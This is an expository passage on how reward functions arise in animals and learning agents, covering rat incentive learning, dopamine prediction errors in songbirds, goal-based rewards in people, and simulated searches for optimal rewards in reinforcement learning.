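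In the devaluation test, a rat eats pellets until they lose their appeal, so it learns directly that they are now worth less. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine removed that opportunity. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for pellets, then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without delivering either reward. A rat that was planning should have favoured the lever, but *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that only the rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty did so. Learning what a reward is worth by consuming it in a new state is called incentive learning, and rats need it after other changes of state too. Rats trained to press for food while hungry don't slow down when suddenly full, and rats trained while full don't speed up when hungry, until they have eaten the food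 in their new state.

Rats with the right experience changed their behaviour without further practice on the lever, so the rats were not acting out of habit. The other rats knew what the lever delivered but had no estimate of how good sugar water would be to a thirsty rat. According to *On the origin of the reward function*, an animal has to learn which bodily states make a particular outcome worth more, even when the reward itself is innate.

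A tasting session doesn't have to change the animal's reward function. A thirsty rat may get the same reward from its first sip of sugar water as from its tenth, but the session changes what the rat expects when deciding whether to press. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* implicates the orbitofrontal cortex in this updating in mice, which is consistent with Miller and colleagues' view that the region serves learning.

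Incentive learning is a problem for the planning version of the homeostatic model, in which the agent estimates how an outcome will affect its body and computes the fall in drive. Sugar water adds to the body's water whether or not the rat is thirsty. Under Duriez and colleagues' learning rule, a hungry rat that drank it should have learned this effect and known at once that it would help with thirst. Dickinson and Balleine's rats did not act on any such knowledge. Either they hadn't learned the effect, or they had learned it in a form they couldn't use for planning.

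### Why a salt cue works without tasting

Robinson and Berridge's rats needed no such session before they rushed to a lever that had always signaled a disgusting salt solution. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain to help control the motivations of future AI, tries to explain why one group of rats knew what its body needed and the other didn't.

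Byrnes proposes that bodily state can change an animal's behaviour by two routes. The first is a general prediction of how good a plan is, which the brain learns from experience. This prediction can extend over many steps, but it will link thirst to sugar water only after the animal has experienced the two together. The second route depends on narrower predictions, such as that salt is about to reach the tongue. These go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, where innate circuits respond according to the state of the body. One circuit might follow the rule "if sodium is low and salt is coming, this is good". It can work in an animal that has never been short of sodium, but only if the circuit receives the narrow prediction, and Byrnes thinks such predictions fade quickly when an outcome is several seconds or several steps away.

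In the salt experiment, the lever appeared for eight seconds and the solution arrived as soon as the lever withdrew. In the sugar-water experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser, open a flap and drink. Balleine found that hunger affected lever pressing and flap opening differently. Rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but they didn't go on to open the flap. Rats that had trained while full were slow to press when hungry but opened the flap often. The smell of food behind the flap might explain this difference, but a later, more systematic study also found that incentive learning mattered more for distant consequences than for immediate ones.

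Dickinson noticed the same thing in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He felt nothing wrong until he could see the fruit, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth. His aversion appeared only when he was near the fruit, so it hadn't stopped him from planning to get some.

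An experiment that Dickinson and a colleague published in 1983 at first looks like a counterexample. Rats in a cage could reach salt water through one door and plain water through another. For half of them, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the rest, the doors' roles were reversed. The experimenters then made the rats crave sodium, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever. The need for sodium made the rats press the lever more without a tasting session, even though the lever was several steps away from the salt.

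But rats whose lever had only ever led to plain water pressed it as often as rats whose lever had led to salt. How much they pressed depended on how much salt water they had tasted in the cage, not on what the lever did. Byrnes's explanation is that the cage itself made them expect salt, the steering subsystem responded with a general "go ahead", and pressing the lever was the obvious thing to do. Of these experiments, this one most clearly separates wanting from planning, because the rats' need changed what they wanted without changing their plan for getting it.

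Delay may not be the whole explanation, since salt and sugar water could also produce predictions of different strength. Past experience is another complication. When Shipley and Colwill repeated the thirst experiment with weaker sugar water, the rats favoured the right action immediately, probably because the weaker solution tasted enough like the plain water they had often drunk when thirsty. Byrnes admits that past experience could also explain the salt result, because the rats, which had supposedly never lacked sodium, may have been slightly short of it at times while eating faintly salty food. Varying the delay between the lever and the salt, in rats raised on a tightly controlled diet, would test the effects of both delay and past experience.

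Byrnes also objects to calling the salt result "model-based". He thinks the term lumps together an innate circuit that responds to salt and a learned model of the world that can predict what happens when you jump in a lake. The complaint is fair for this case, because behaviour that adjusts instantly to a new need could come from either mechanism.

### Where the two questions run together

An animal can't always decide what to pursue before it works out how to get it, because the method has drawbacks. A hungry animal that judged food only by taste would set off for meals that take more energy to get than they provide. O'Reilly and colleagues' simulated rat chose water over vegetables only after it activated a plan to approach the vegetables, along with the memory of their bitterness. Real rats with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, are less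 willing to choose a large reward that takes effort.

Planning also depends on valuation, because a planner has to judge outcomes that it only imagines. The parts of the brain that compute reward from food respond to tastes, nutrients and changes in the blood, and an imagined pellet provides none of these. Byrnes suggests that predictions reach these innate circuits directly. If they don't, the planner has to rely on a learned estimate of the reward. Incentive learning shows that this estimate can be badly out of date even when the reward function is working normally.

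Dopamine recordings mix the two as well. When an animal moves toward a reward it knows about, dopamine in the ventral striatum often ramps up along the way. Temporal difference learning predicts no such ramp in a well-trained animal, because each step is as good as the last one led it to expect. One explanation is that the brain uses planning to train its stored values. The error then compares the stored value of the present place with the best available estimate of the next, which blends a stored value with one inferred from knowledge of the route:

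δ(t) = r(t) + γ·[ k·V_inferred(t+1) + (1 − k)·V_stored(t+1) ] − V_stored(t)

k is the weight the brain gives to the inferred value. For example, suppose a mouse is approaching a reward of 1, with γ and k both set to 0.5 for simplicity. The mouse already knows the way, so it infers values of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for the last four places before the reward, but its stored values are still 0. As it moves from each place to the next, the errors ramp up from 0.0625 to 0.125 to 0.25. Once the stored values match the inferred ones, all three errors are 0.

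Several findings fit this account. Guru and colleagues saw ramps appear within a few visits to a new reward, shrink over long training, and return when the rewards moved. Krausz and colleagues found that the result of one visit to a goal changed the ramp on the next visit, even when the animal came by a different route, so the change can't have spread step by step along a path the animal had just taken. Kim and colleagues suddenly moved mice closer to the reward in a virtual corridor, and dopamine jumped by an amount that depended on the size of the move, as an error signal should. However, uncertainty about position could also produce ramps, and the proposed direct connection from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons still needs to be tested.

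If the account is right, a dopamine response to a cue can reflect planning as well as past reward, which makes it an even less direct measure of what the animal finds rewarding. But r is still a separate term in the equation, because planning changes the predictions on either side of r and not the rule that produces r. A useful experiment would change the animal's need between visits, as Dickinson and Balleine did, and record the dopamine ramp on the next approach. If the ramp toward sugar water grew as soon as a mouse became thirsty, the mouse's inferred values would depend directly on its bodily state. If the ramp grew only after the mouse had tasted sugar water while thirsty, those values would depend on the same learned estimate that limits a rat at the lever.

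## Birdsong and personal goals as rewards without an outside payoff

Food, water and salt change the body of the animal that consumes them, which is an obvious reason for its brain to treat them as rewards. A young zebra finch gets no such reward for practising its song. It sings tens or hundreds of thousands of renditions over many weeks and improves without being fed for good ones, so its brain must have some way of evaluating its attempts.

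### How a zebra finch learns its song

Male zebra finches copy the song of an adult tutor, usually their father. *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning* (Qi, 2024) divides the process into two overlapping stages. In the first, between about 25 and 60 days after hatching, the bird memorizes the tutor's song, which has three to seven syllables in a fairly fixed order. Biologists call this memory the template. Hearing the song as few as forty times a day can be enough, but a bird that first hears it after this period never forms a template.

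Practice runs from about day 40 to day 90. The bird starts with something like babbling, moves on to recognizable but variable syllables, and ends with a song that hardly changes between renditions. During this stage it needs to hear itself, but not the tutor. The clearest evidence comes from white-crowned sparrows, in which eight to ten months can separate memorization from practice. When researchers deafened sparrows during this gap, the birds' song developed badly, even though they had already memorized a tutor's song. The usual explanation is that a bird compares its own singing with the memorized template and keeps the variations that bring its song closer to it.

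### Dopamine after a wrong note

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, tested whether dopamine neurons take part in this comparison by altering what adult males heard as they sang. Each time a bird sang a chosen syllable, a computer randomly either played a 50-millisecond sound over it or left it unchanged. The added sound was either a piece of another of the bird's syllables or a synthetic sound resembling part of its song.

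Of the 125 midbrain neurons the researchers recorded, 17 responded differently to distorted and clean syllables. Their firing fell by 75% on average after a distorted syllable and rose by 77% after a clean one, at the moment when the distortion would have come. The researchers traced connections from 14 neurons to Area X, a part of the striatum that finches need for learning song, and 13 of those neurons showed this pattern.

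A rise after an undistorted syllable makes sense if the bird has learned to expect distortion there. To test this, the researchers distorted one syllable in about 49% of renditions and another in about 20%. If an undistorted syllable scores 1 and a distorted one 0, the prediction errors should be as follows.

| | Distorted 49% of the time | Distorted 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 0.51 | 0.80 |
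| Error after a clean syllable | +0.49 | +0.20 |
| Measured rise in firing | 67% | 22% |
| Error after a distorted syllable | −0.51 | −0.80 |
| Measured fall in firing | 59% | 63% |

The rises fit well. The falls should have differed too, and they didn't, although dopamine neurons in mammals also scale their dips only weakly.

When the researchers played clean and distorted recordings of a bird's song while it was silent, the same neurons responded equally to both. The distortion was therefore bad only as the result of the bird's own attempt to sing, not as a noise the bird disliked in general. Movement sensors on the birds also showed no effect of the distortion, which is hard to reconcile with Bakhurin and colleagues' claim that dopamine tracks movement.

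The birds also learned from the distortion. When the computer distorted only the low-pitched versions of a syllable, the bird began to sing it higher, and distorting only the high-pitched versions had the opposite effect. Qi cites experiments in which researchers produced a similar shift in pitch by using light to control the dopamine input to Area X.

### Dopamine during natural practice

Adult birds responding to computer-generated errors are in a very different situation from juveniles making their own. Two papers published in *Nature* on the same day in March 2025 supplied much of the missing evidence on juveniles.

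Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) describes a Duke University study in which young male birds practised singing alone in soundproof rooms. A juvenile's syllables change in many ways at once, which makes its progress hard to judge, so the team used a neural network that estimated a bird's age from a single syllable. A syllable counted as good if it sounded older than the bird's usual efforts. Dopamine in the brain's song region was higher for the most mature tenth of syllables than for the least mature tenth. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor there slowed learning without reducing how much the birds sang, so the drug hadn't just made them less keen to practise.

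The dopamine signal also rose with the length and loudness of a syllable. Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, found a second source of dopamine besides the midbrain neurons. Inputs from a region that helps produce song act through another chemical messenger, acetylcholine, to raise dopamine locally. The birds needed both chemicals to learn, but only dopamine tracked the quality of the song.

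In the other paper, Jonathan Kasdin and colleagues at Columbia University recorded six young finches for 40 days and compared each syllable with the version that the bird eventually sang as an adult. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Songbirds Highlight Dopamine's Role in Learning*, dopamine in Area X surged after renditions closer to the adult version and fell after more distant ones. The Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025) adds that the song later shifted toward the renditions that had been followed by more dopamine. The bird's expectation also seemed to draw on many past attempts, not only the latest one.

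Both teams measured a syllable's quality by how adult it sounded. But if dopamine strengthens whatever it follows, a bird's adult song will come to resemble its high-dopamine renditions, whatever caused the dopamine. A finch that found loudness rewarding, for example, would end up singing loudly, and its louder early attempts would then look more adult. The results are therefore better evidence that dopamine teaches the bird than that dopamine reflects a match to the template. The template is still by far the most likely source, because finches do end up with a copy of the tutor's song. Since the copies are imperfect, a direct test could compare dopamine on renditions that are equally close to the bird's own adult song but differ in how close they are to the tutor's.

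Adult finches still depend on dopamine after they have mastered their song. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that bursts of dopamine moved from later parts of a song sequence toward its beginning as the song matured. When they suppressed dopamine signalling at those beginnings in adults, the song slowly deteriorated. The shift loosely resembles the way a prediction error moves from the cheese to the sound that predicts it, but a finch starts its own song, so the start can hardly surprise it.

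### When a female is listening

In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) offered water to thirsty adult male songbirds that could also sing or court a female. A light signaled when they could get water by pecking a spout. When alone and silent, the birds responded to the light about 78% of the time. They responded less often while singing, and least often while singing to a female. Their dopamine response to the light shrank as well.

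The dopamine response to wrong notes also weakened when a male sang to a female. In Area X, the difference between clean and distorted syllables scored 7.4 when he sang alone and 3.4 when he sang to her. Her calls now triggered a dopamine response in Area X, which was strong when she called during his song (4.5) and weak when he was silent (1.9). Knocks and recorded female calls had no reliable effect, so an unexpected noise wasn't enough to trigger the response.

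A neighbouring part of the striatum responded to water about as strongly as Area X did, but it rarely responded to distorted syllables and responded only weakly to the female's calls. These results again fit Barto's description of an organism with several learning components, each receiving its own reward signal, better than they fit the idea of one signal sent everywhere.

A mistake therefore seems to matter less to a male when he is with a female than when he is alone, much as salt is worth less to a rat that has plenty of sodium. Another possible explanation is that a courting male hears his own mistakes less clearly. Roeser and colleagues don't know how the dopamine neurons change their responses, but they suggest that a male's priorities may alter how his cortex responds to the sound of his own song. If so, the female's presence would change an input to the reward function without changing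 how much accuracy matters.

### What evolution supplies and what the tutor supplies

The simplest way to write the finch's reward is

r = match(S, T)

where S is what the bird hears itself sing and T is the template. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) makes the general point that anyone who learns a skill without outside rewards has to construct an internal reward function that represents good performance. The finch builds part of it and inherits the rest.

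A finch inherits the urge to sing and to match a song it has heard. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression*, note that finches sing many renditions with no apparent listener. Temporarily preventing them from singing increased their motivation to sing, much as going without water increases thirst.

The template T comes mostly, but not entirely, from experience. *Mind the gap* (Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama, 2016) describes zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches. The young birds learned Bengalese syllables but sang them with the silent gaps of zebra finch song. So evolution also fixes part of T, and the bird learns the rest from its foster father.

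Evolution alone set the reward rule for thirst, but evolution and a particular adult male together set the rule for song, so nobody could work out a finch's reward function from its genes without knowing whom it had listened to. Song is also the best example so far of learning that changes the reward function itself, because the same syllable, from a bird in the same condition, should earn a different reward after a different tutor. A defender of fixed reward functions can reply that T is just another input, like the body's sodium level. That is a legitimate way to write the equation, but it puts much of the bird's goal into the inputs.

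The finch has little control over the result. After the early period, it can't adopt whatever it sings as its new standard. If it could, every rendition would be perfect and it would have no reason to improve.

The finch's persistence suggests that the tutor's song is not an ordinary secondary reward, attractive because it came with a father who brought food. A secondary reward normally loses its power when the primary reward stops following it, but a juvenile practises for weeks without any food depending on its song. The playback result is also evidence against this explanation. When silent birds heard recordings of their own song, the clean version did not produce more dopamine than the distorted one, as would be expected if the sound itself had become rewarding.

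### Goals as rewards in people

People also work hard for results that do nothing for their bodies, such as a finished crossword. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, start from what they call the reward paradox. A video game player receives points, but an animal in nature does not. It tastes an apple and has to infer from the taste what the apple is worth. Evolution may have built in this inference for food, but it is harder to see how it could have made a committed vegetarian place a low value on a hamburger.

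One proposal extends homeostatic reward to goals that people learn. A person might have a setpoint for savings, professional status or moral worth as well as for temperature. An action's value is how much it reduces the person's distance from these setpoints. This would explain why people sometimes finish a task they know will leave them worse off. Finishing it moves them closer to a setpoint even when there is no outside reward.

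Ordinary experiments can easily fail to distinguish this account from the usual one. Suppose a monkey is 20 millilitres short of water and earns 1 millilitre per trial. A model that equates reward with juice assigns a reward of 1 to each trial. A model that measures distance to the setpoint also assigns 1, because the distance falls from 20 to 19 and then to 18. The two models differ only once the monkey has had enough, and Juechems and Summerfield point out that the researcher has usually ended the session by then.

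McDougle and colleagues (2022), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel, Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, tested whether meeting an arbitrary goal can act as a reward. People learned by trial and error from unfamiliar images that counted as success only because they matched the current goal. Because the images were new, they couldn't have gained their value from earlier pairings with money or food. The images substituted for familiar rewards such as points, and brain imaging showed reward-like signals in regions connected with dopamine. Activity in the prefrontal cortex appeared to help shape those signals.

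This still doesn't show that people valued the images for their own sake. The review *On the origin of the reward function* raises this problem for any laboratory task with instructions. A participant may want to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter, and may try to get the right answer only for that reason. On this reading, the goal defines success, but the participant cares about succeeding because of an older reward. Juechems and Summerfield's account has a related difficulty, because it must explain why a person adopts one setpoint and not another.

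### Can a neutral outcome become an end in itself?

The same review examines whether outcomes that start out neutral can become incentives, meaning things an animal wants as ends and not only as means. Its main evidence is a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, in which rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with a drug that made the rats ill, so the rats no longer wanted it. When the rats were later given a lever that produced only the cue, they still pressed it. A rat that wanted the cue only as a way to get sugar water should not have pressed the lever. The review concludes that the cue had become part of the reward function.

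The result rules out a planner that pressed to get the sugar water, but a model-free learner with a fixed reward function would behave the same way. Suppose the cue has a stored value of 1 from its earlier pairings and the lever has a value of 0. When a press produces the cue, the prediction error is 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 (with γ at 1), which strengthens pressing even though the reward r is zero. Making the rat ill after sugar water does not change the cue's stored value.

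If the cue only has a stored value, that value should fall as the cue keeps appearing with nothing after it, because each appearance now ends in a negative prediction error. A cue that had become an end in itself would continue to attract the rats. Finches show something like this persistence when they practise for weeks, so song is a stronger case of an acquired reward than the rats' cue.

The review also proposes a social route, imitative incentive learning, in which one individual adopts another's goals. It suggests that this evolved because it makes cooperation easier and lets people benefit fully from learning from each other. A finch does something similar in the narrow domain of song, but it copies the tutor's performance and doesn't need to know the tutor's goal.

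### Misreading behaviour by counting the wrong reward

Researchers who count only the juice, water or money delivered as reward can mistake a different goal for a failure to learn. For example, someone who modelled water as the only reward in Roeser and colleagues' study would see a thirsty male bird that was courting a female ignore a light that predicted water, and might conclude that he had forgotten what the light meant.

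Human choices about money cause subtler trouble. A dollar feels better to people when the alternative was nothing than when the alternative was ten dollars, and options they meet in the first setting gain value from it. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, account for this by mixing the money with an internal signal for reaching a goal, such as getting the better of the available outcomes. For illustration, count ten dollars as 1 and one dollar as 0.1, and give the money and the goal equal weight:

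- The dollar that was the better outcome is worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55.
- The dollar that was the worse outcome is worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

A model that counts only money values both options at 0.1, so it can explain the preference between them only as error. But an older explanation, that people rescale each payment to the range on offer, predicts the same preference without assuming a goal. Across seven studies, Molinaro and Collins found that their model, which includes a goal, performed as well as the rescaling model or better.

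### Working backwards to the reward

A modeller who can't assume the reward may be able to infer it from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function under which the behaviour makes sense. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, include it among several methods for recovering the brain's reward functions, which they hope could help specify how AI systems should behave. Toutounji, Zai and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring birdsong neural learning mechanisms from behavior*, take a related approach. They fit reinforcement learning models to the song learning of juvenile finches, which match their syllables to a tutor's before they get the order right.

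A single reward function can never be identified from behaviour alone. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because nothing the agent could do would be better. More plausible alternatives remain even when that one is excluded. For example, one finch's reward might be how well each syllable matches the template, while another's might be how much the match has improved since the last attempt. The algebra that Keramati and Gutkin applied to drive shows that, with discounting, both finches would prefer the same songs.

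Recording dopamine doesn't answer the question either, even if dopamine is a perfect prediction error. Suppose both birds average a match of 0.6 and have learned accurate values, with a discount factor γ of 0.5. The last syllable scored 0.5 and the next scores 0.8.

| | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for improving |
|---|---|---|
| Value beforehand | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the new syllable | 0.8 | 0.3 |
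| Value afterwards | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Prediction error | 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.2) − 0.1 = 0.1 |

The second bird's error is half the first bird's after every syllable. A dopamine sensor can't reveal this difference because it has no absolute scale. The finding that a finch's expectation reflects many past attempts doesn't help tell the birds apart either, because once the improving bird's values are accurate, its error no longer depends on its last attempt.

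Experiments can still rule out candidates by changing something the reward might depend on. Gadagkar and colleagues ruled out a simple dislike of the noise by playing it to silent birds. Recording at the very start of practice, before the bird has learned what to expect, might be the best way to separate matching from improving. If all values are still zero and two syllables in a row each score 0.8, a bird rewarded for matching would have two prediction errors of about 0.8, while a bird rewarded for improving would have a second error close to 0. Even this test assumes that evolution hasn't already given young finches expectations about their own singing.

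## Simulated evolution of reward functions

Researchers can't replay the evolution of an animal's reward function, but they can simulate the process on a computer. In 2009, Singh and colleagues did this to find out what reward functions would reward if selection kept the ones that led to the highest fitness. The winning functions rewarded fitness but also things that weren't part of the fitness measure, and agents that learned from them were fitter than agents rewarded for fitness alone.

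### The optimal reward problem

The search needs a learning agent, a set R of candidate reward functions, a range of environments in which the agent might be born, and a fitness function F. F takes the history h of a whole life and returns one number, such as the number of meals eaten. The optimal reward function r* is the candidate that gives the agent the highest expected fitness:

r* = argmax over r in R of E[ F(h) ]

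The expectation E averages over environments and over chance events within each life. To estimate it for one candidate, the researchers put a new agent in a randomly chosen environment, let it learn from that candidate's rewards for its whole life, and score the life with F, which the agent never receives. They repeat this for many lives and average the scores.

R always includes a reward function that rewards exactly what F counts, so the best reward function in R does at least as well as this one. Experiments are needed to show whether it does better.

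### An agent that needs water only so that it can eat

In the first experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps in a 6 × 6 grid, divided by walls into four connected rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and these locations changed only between lives. The agent could move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating relieved its hunger for one step. Drinking relieved its thirst, which then returned with a probability of 0.1 on each step. A thirsty agent couldn't eat. Fitness rose by 1 for every step on which the agent wasn't hungry, and drinking added nothing to it.

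The agent was a simple model-free learner. A candidate reward function assigned one number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 candidates. This one won:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent spent most of its life hungry, so the top row matters most. A hungry agent received 0.04 less reward per step if it was also thirsty, even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every candidate that beat the best hunger-only rule penalized thirst, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Only a narrow range of penalties was useful. Some candidates rewarded being free of thirst so heavily that the agents drank constantly and seldom ate.

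A thirst penalty shortens the chain of events the agent has to learn, because the first drink immediately improves its reward. Without the penalty, drinking gains value only after the agent has learned that eating is rewarding and that it has to drink first.

The best reward function also gives negative rewards for hunger, which probably help the agent explore. The agent's action values all start near 0. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the agent tries an action that leaves it hungry and thirsty. That action's value falls to about −0.025, so actions it hasn't tried now look better. If hunger carried no penalty, the value would stay near 0 and the agent would have less reason to try anything else. Reward functions that gave a positive reward for eating and 0 otherwise did very poorly.

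Water was useful in all of these worlds, so a reward function could encode its importance. The route from water to food varied, so each agent had to learn the route and store it in its values. Singh and colleagues expect the same division in animals, with primary reward reflecting what stays the same across lives and learned values reflecting the place where each animal lives.

### Playing with empty boxes

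The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it during that step. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal added 1 to fitness. In one version, life lasted 10,000 steps and there was food throughout. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

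Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the winners from about 54,000 candidates.

| State | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
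| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both winning reward functions made it worthwhile to open a box even when the agent got no food from it. In the second version, opening a box only reduced the loss from 0.05 to 0.01, but that was enough because the agent chose actions by comparing them. It spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, which looks a lot like play. When food appeared, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, so it ate at a nearly steady rate from then on. An agent rewarded only for fitness did not start learning that boxes lead to food until that point.

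The winning agents also ran back and forth between the boxes. An open box stayed open for ten steps on average, and the trip to the other one was usually shorter. Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some other candidate rewards kept both boxes open more of the time than the winning agents did, but they didn't stop to eat.

These results bear on an old problem in psychology. Monkeys work for hours on mechanical puzzles without being given food, and hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place before they eat. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation. It is hard to explain as a learned association with food, since children explore very soon after birth and exploring stays attractive when no food follows. Singh and colleagues treat the rewards for exploring and for eating as equally primary. Eating is more closely connected to reproductive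 success than play is, but there is no sharp line between them. A finch that practises for weeks without food as a reward fits this description well.

### Why a limited learner benefits from a different reward

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) explains why an agent can get more food when its reward isn't simply food. The agent may have too little time to learn, look only a few steps ahead, or have a faulty model of its world, and a different reward can compensate for these limits.

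They tested this with a simulated bird in three dead-end corridors. A worm was at the end of one corridor, and after the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer's objective was the number of worms eaten. The bird planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and it had to look 8 steps ahead to plan the longest trip to a worm. If a bird looked only 3 steps ahead and the worm was 6 steps away, none of its plans would include a reward, and it would move at random.

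The researchers therefore added a bonus for neglected actions, equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. The bonus is 0 for an action the bird has just taken, 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. For each planning depth, they then searched for the best weights on the bonus and on eating.

With no planning, the bird acted at random, so no reward function could help. At a planning depth of 8 or more, the bird already did as well as possible with the designer's objective, so the bonus added nothing. At depths in between, the bonus helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

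A second version removed the limit on planning but hid the worm until the bird reached it. The bird planned as if its current view were complete, so it couldn't take into account which corridors it had just found empty. Over 10,000 steps, it ate 1.1 worms on average when it was rewarded only for eating. A bird that moved at random ate 61. With the best reward function, which gave eating a weight of 0.147 and the bonus a weight of 0.989, the bird ate 409.

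In two other environments, the bird's model was wrong about one part of the world. One contained a dark room where the bird couldn't tell two positions apart. With the designer's objective, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, always expecting to get through. The other contained a fan that blew the bird away from the worm. The table gives worms eaten per step in runs of 200,000 steps. The last column is for an agent that keeps track of where it has looked (in the hidden-worm environment) or always avoids the place its model gets wrong (in the other two).

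| Environment | Designer's objective | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The best reward functions for the dark room and the fan heavily penalized places where the bird's predictions kept failing and gave a small bonus for rarely tried actions. This is nearly the opposite of rewarding curiosity. The best reward depends on the learner's limitations. Going where it hasn't been lately helps a bird that can't see the worm, but a bird that can't correct its model does better by avoiding whatever confuses it.

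Singh and colleagues contrast these rewards with Ng and colleagues' shaping rewards, which never change which behaviour is best and whose effect fades as the agent learns. The effect of a shaping reward for opening boxes might have faded during the 10,000 steps without food. No shaping reward could have helped the bird with the hidden worm, because staying stuck was the best behaviour according to its faulty model.

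Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent would do just as well with the designer's own objective. This almost follows from their definition, since they let the unlimited agent follow any possible rule for choosing actions from its history, and no reward function can improve on the best of all such rules. An agent that is unlimited in this sense must start with the right assumptions about its world, as well as being fast and far-sighted. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion about people. If people fully understood how the world works, evolution would work best by making them want as many descendants as possible. Since they don't, it works better by making them want food and sex.

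### People who write rewards by hand

Human designers face the same problem, because their learners are limited too. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) collects examples from games. For Go, a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss was enough. For the video game Dota, OpenAI's team combined many signals from the game, and expert players chose the weights. When the team rewarded only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower. Sony's racing program earned reward for progress around the track. It learned to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a collision, so its designers added a reward for overtaking.

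Most designers find such rewards by trial and error. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward function that way. They then tested whether a reward function that suits one learner also suits another, using a version of the food-and-water grid with episodes of 200 steps.

They first ranked 5,196 reward functions by how long each kept a simple learner fed, then repeated this with different settings. A correlation of 1 would mean two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions written by people and found correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. In the most extreme case, the same reward function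 kept agents fed for 232,055 steps with an algorithm called DDQN and 107 steps with one called A2C. When the researchers ran 30 more trials, the gap shrank to roughly 139,000 against 15,000 steps but was still clear. A smaller gap was expected because they had picked this pair for its large gap.

Next, they gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Most were doctoral students, and all had done research with reinforcement learning or taken a class that covered it in depth. Twenty-two of them tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Booth and colleagues classed 15 of the 22 (68%) as having overfit, because each had discarded a reward function that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition doesn't require the submitted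 function to have done better with the person's own algorithm, so some of the 15 may simply have chosen badly.

The other finding, which is harder to dispute, is that 16 of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward function that was wrong for the task, so that even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing in some layouts. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being fed and not thirsty. An agent can collect 0.3 on almost every step by standing at the water and drinking forever, even though the order of the rewards looks sensible. Most participants (83%) ranked the states from worst to best in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Singh and colleagues' winner gives −0.01 for the same hungry, unthirsty state, so its agent loses a little by staying at the water.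 Their search did not involve reasoning about the problem, but it tested every candidate by how much the agent ate, which would have exposed the mistake.

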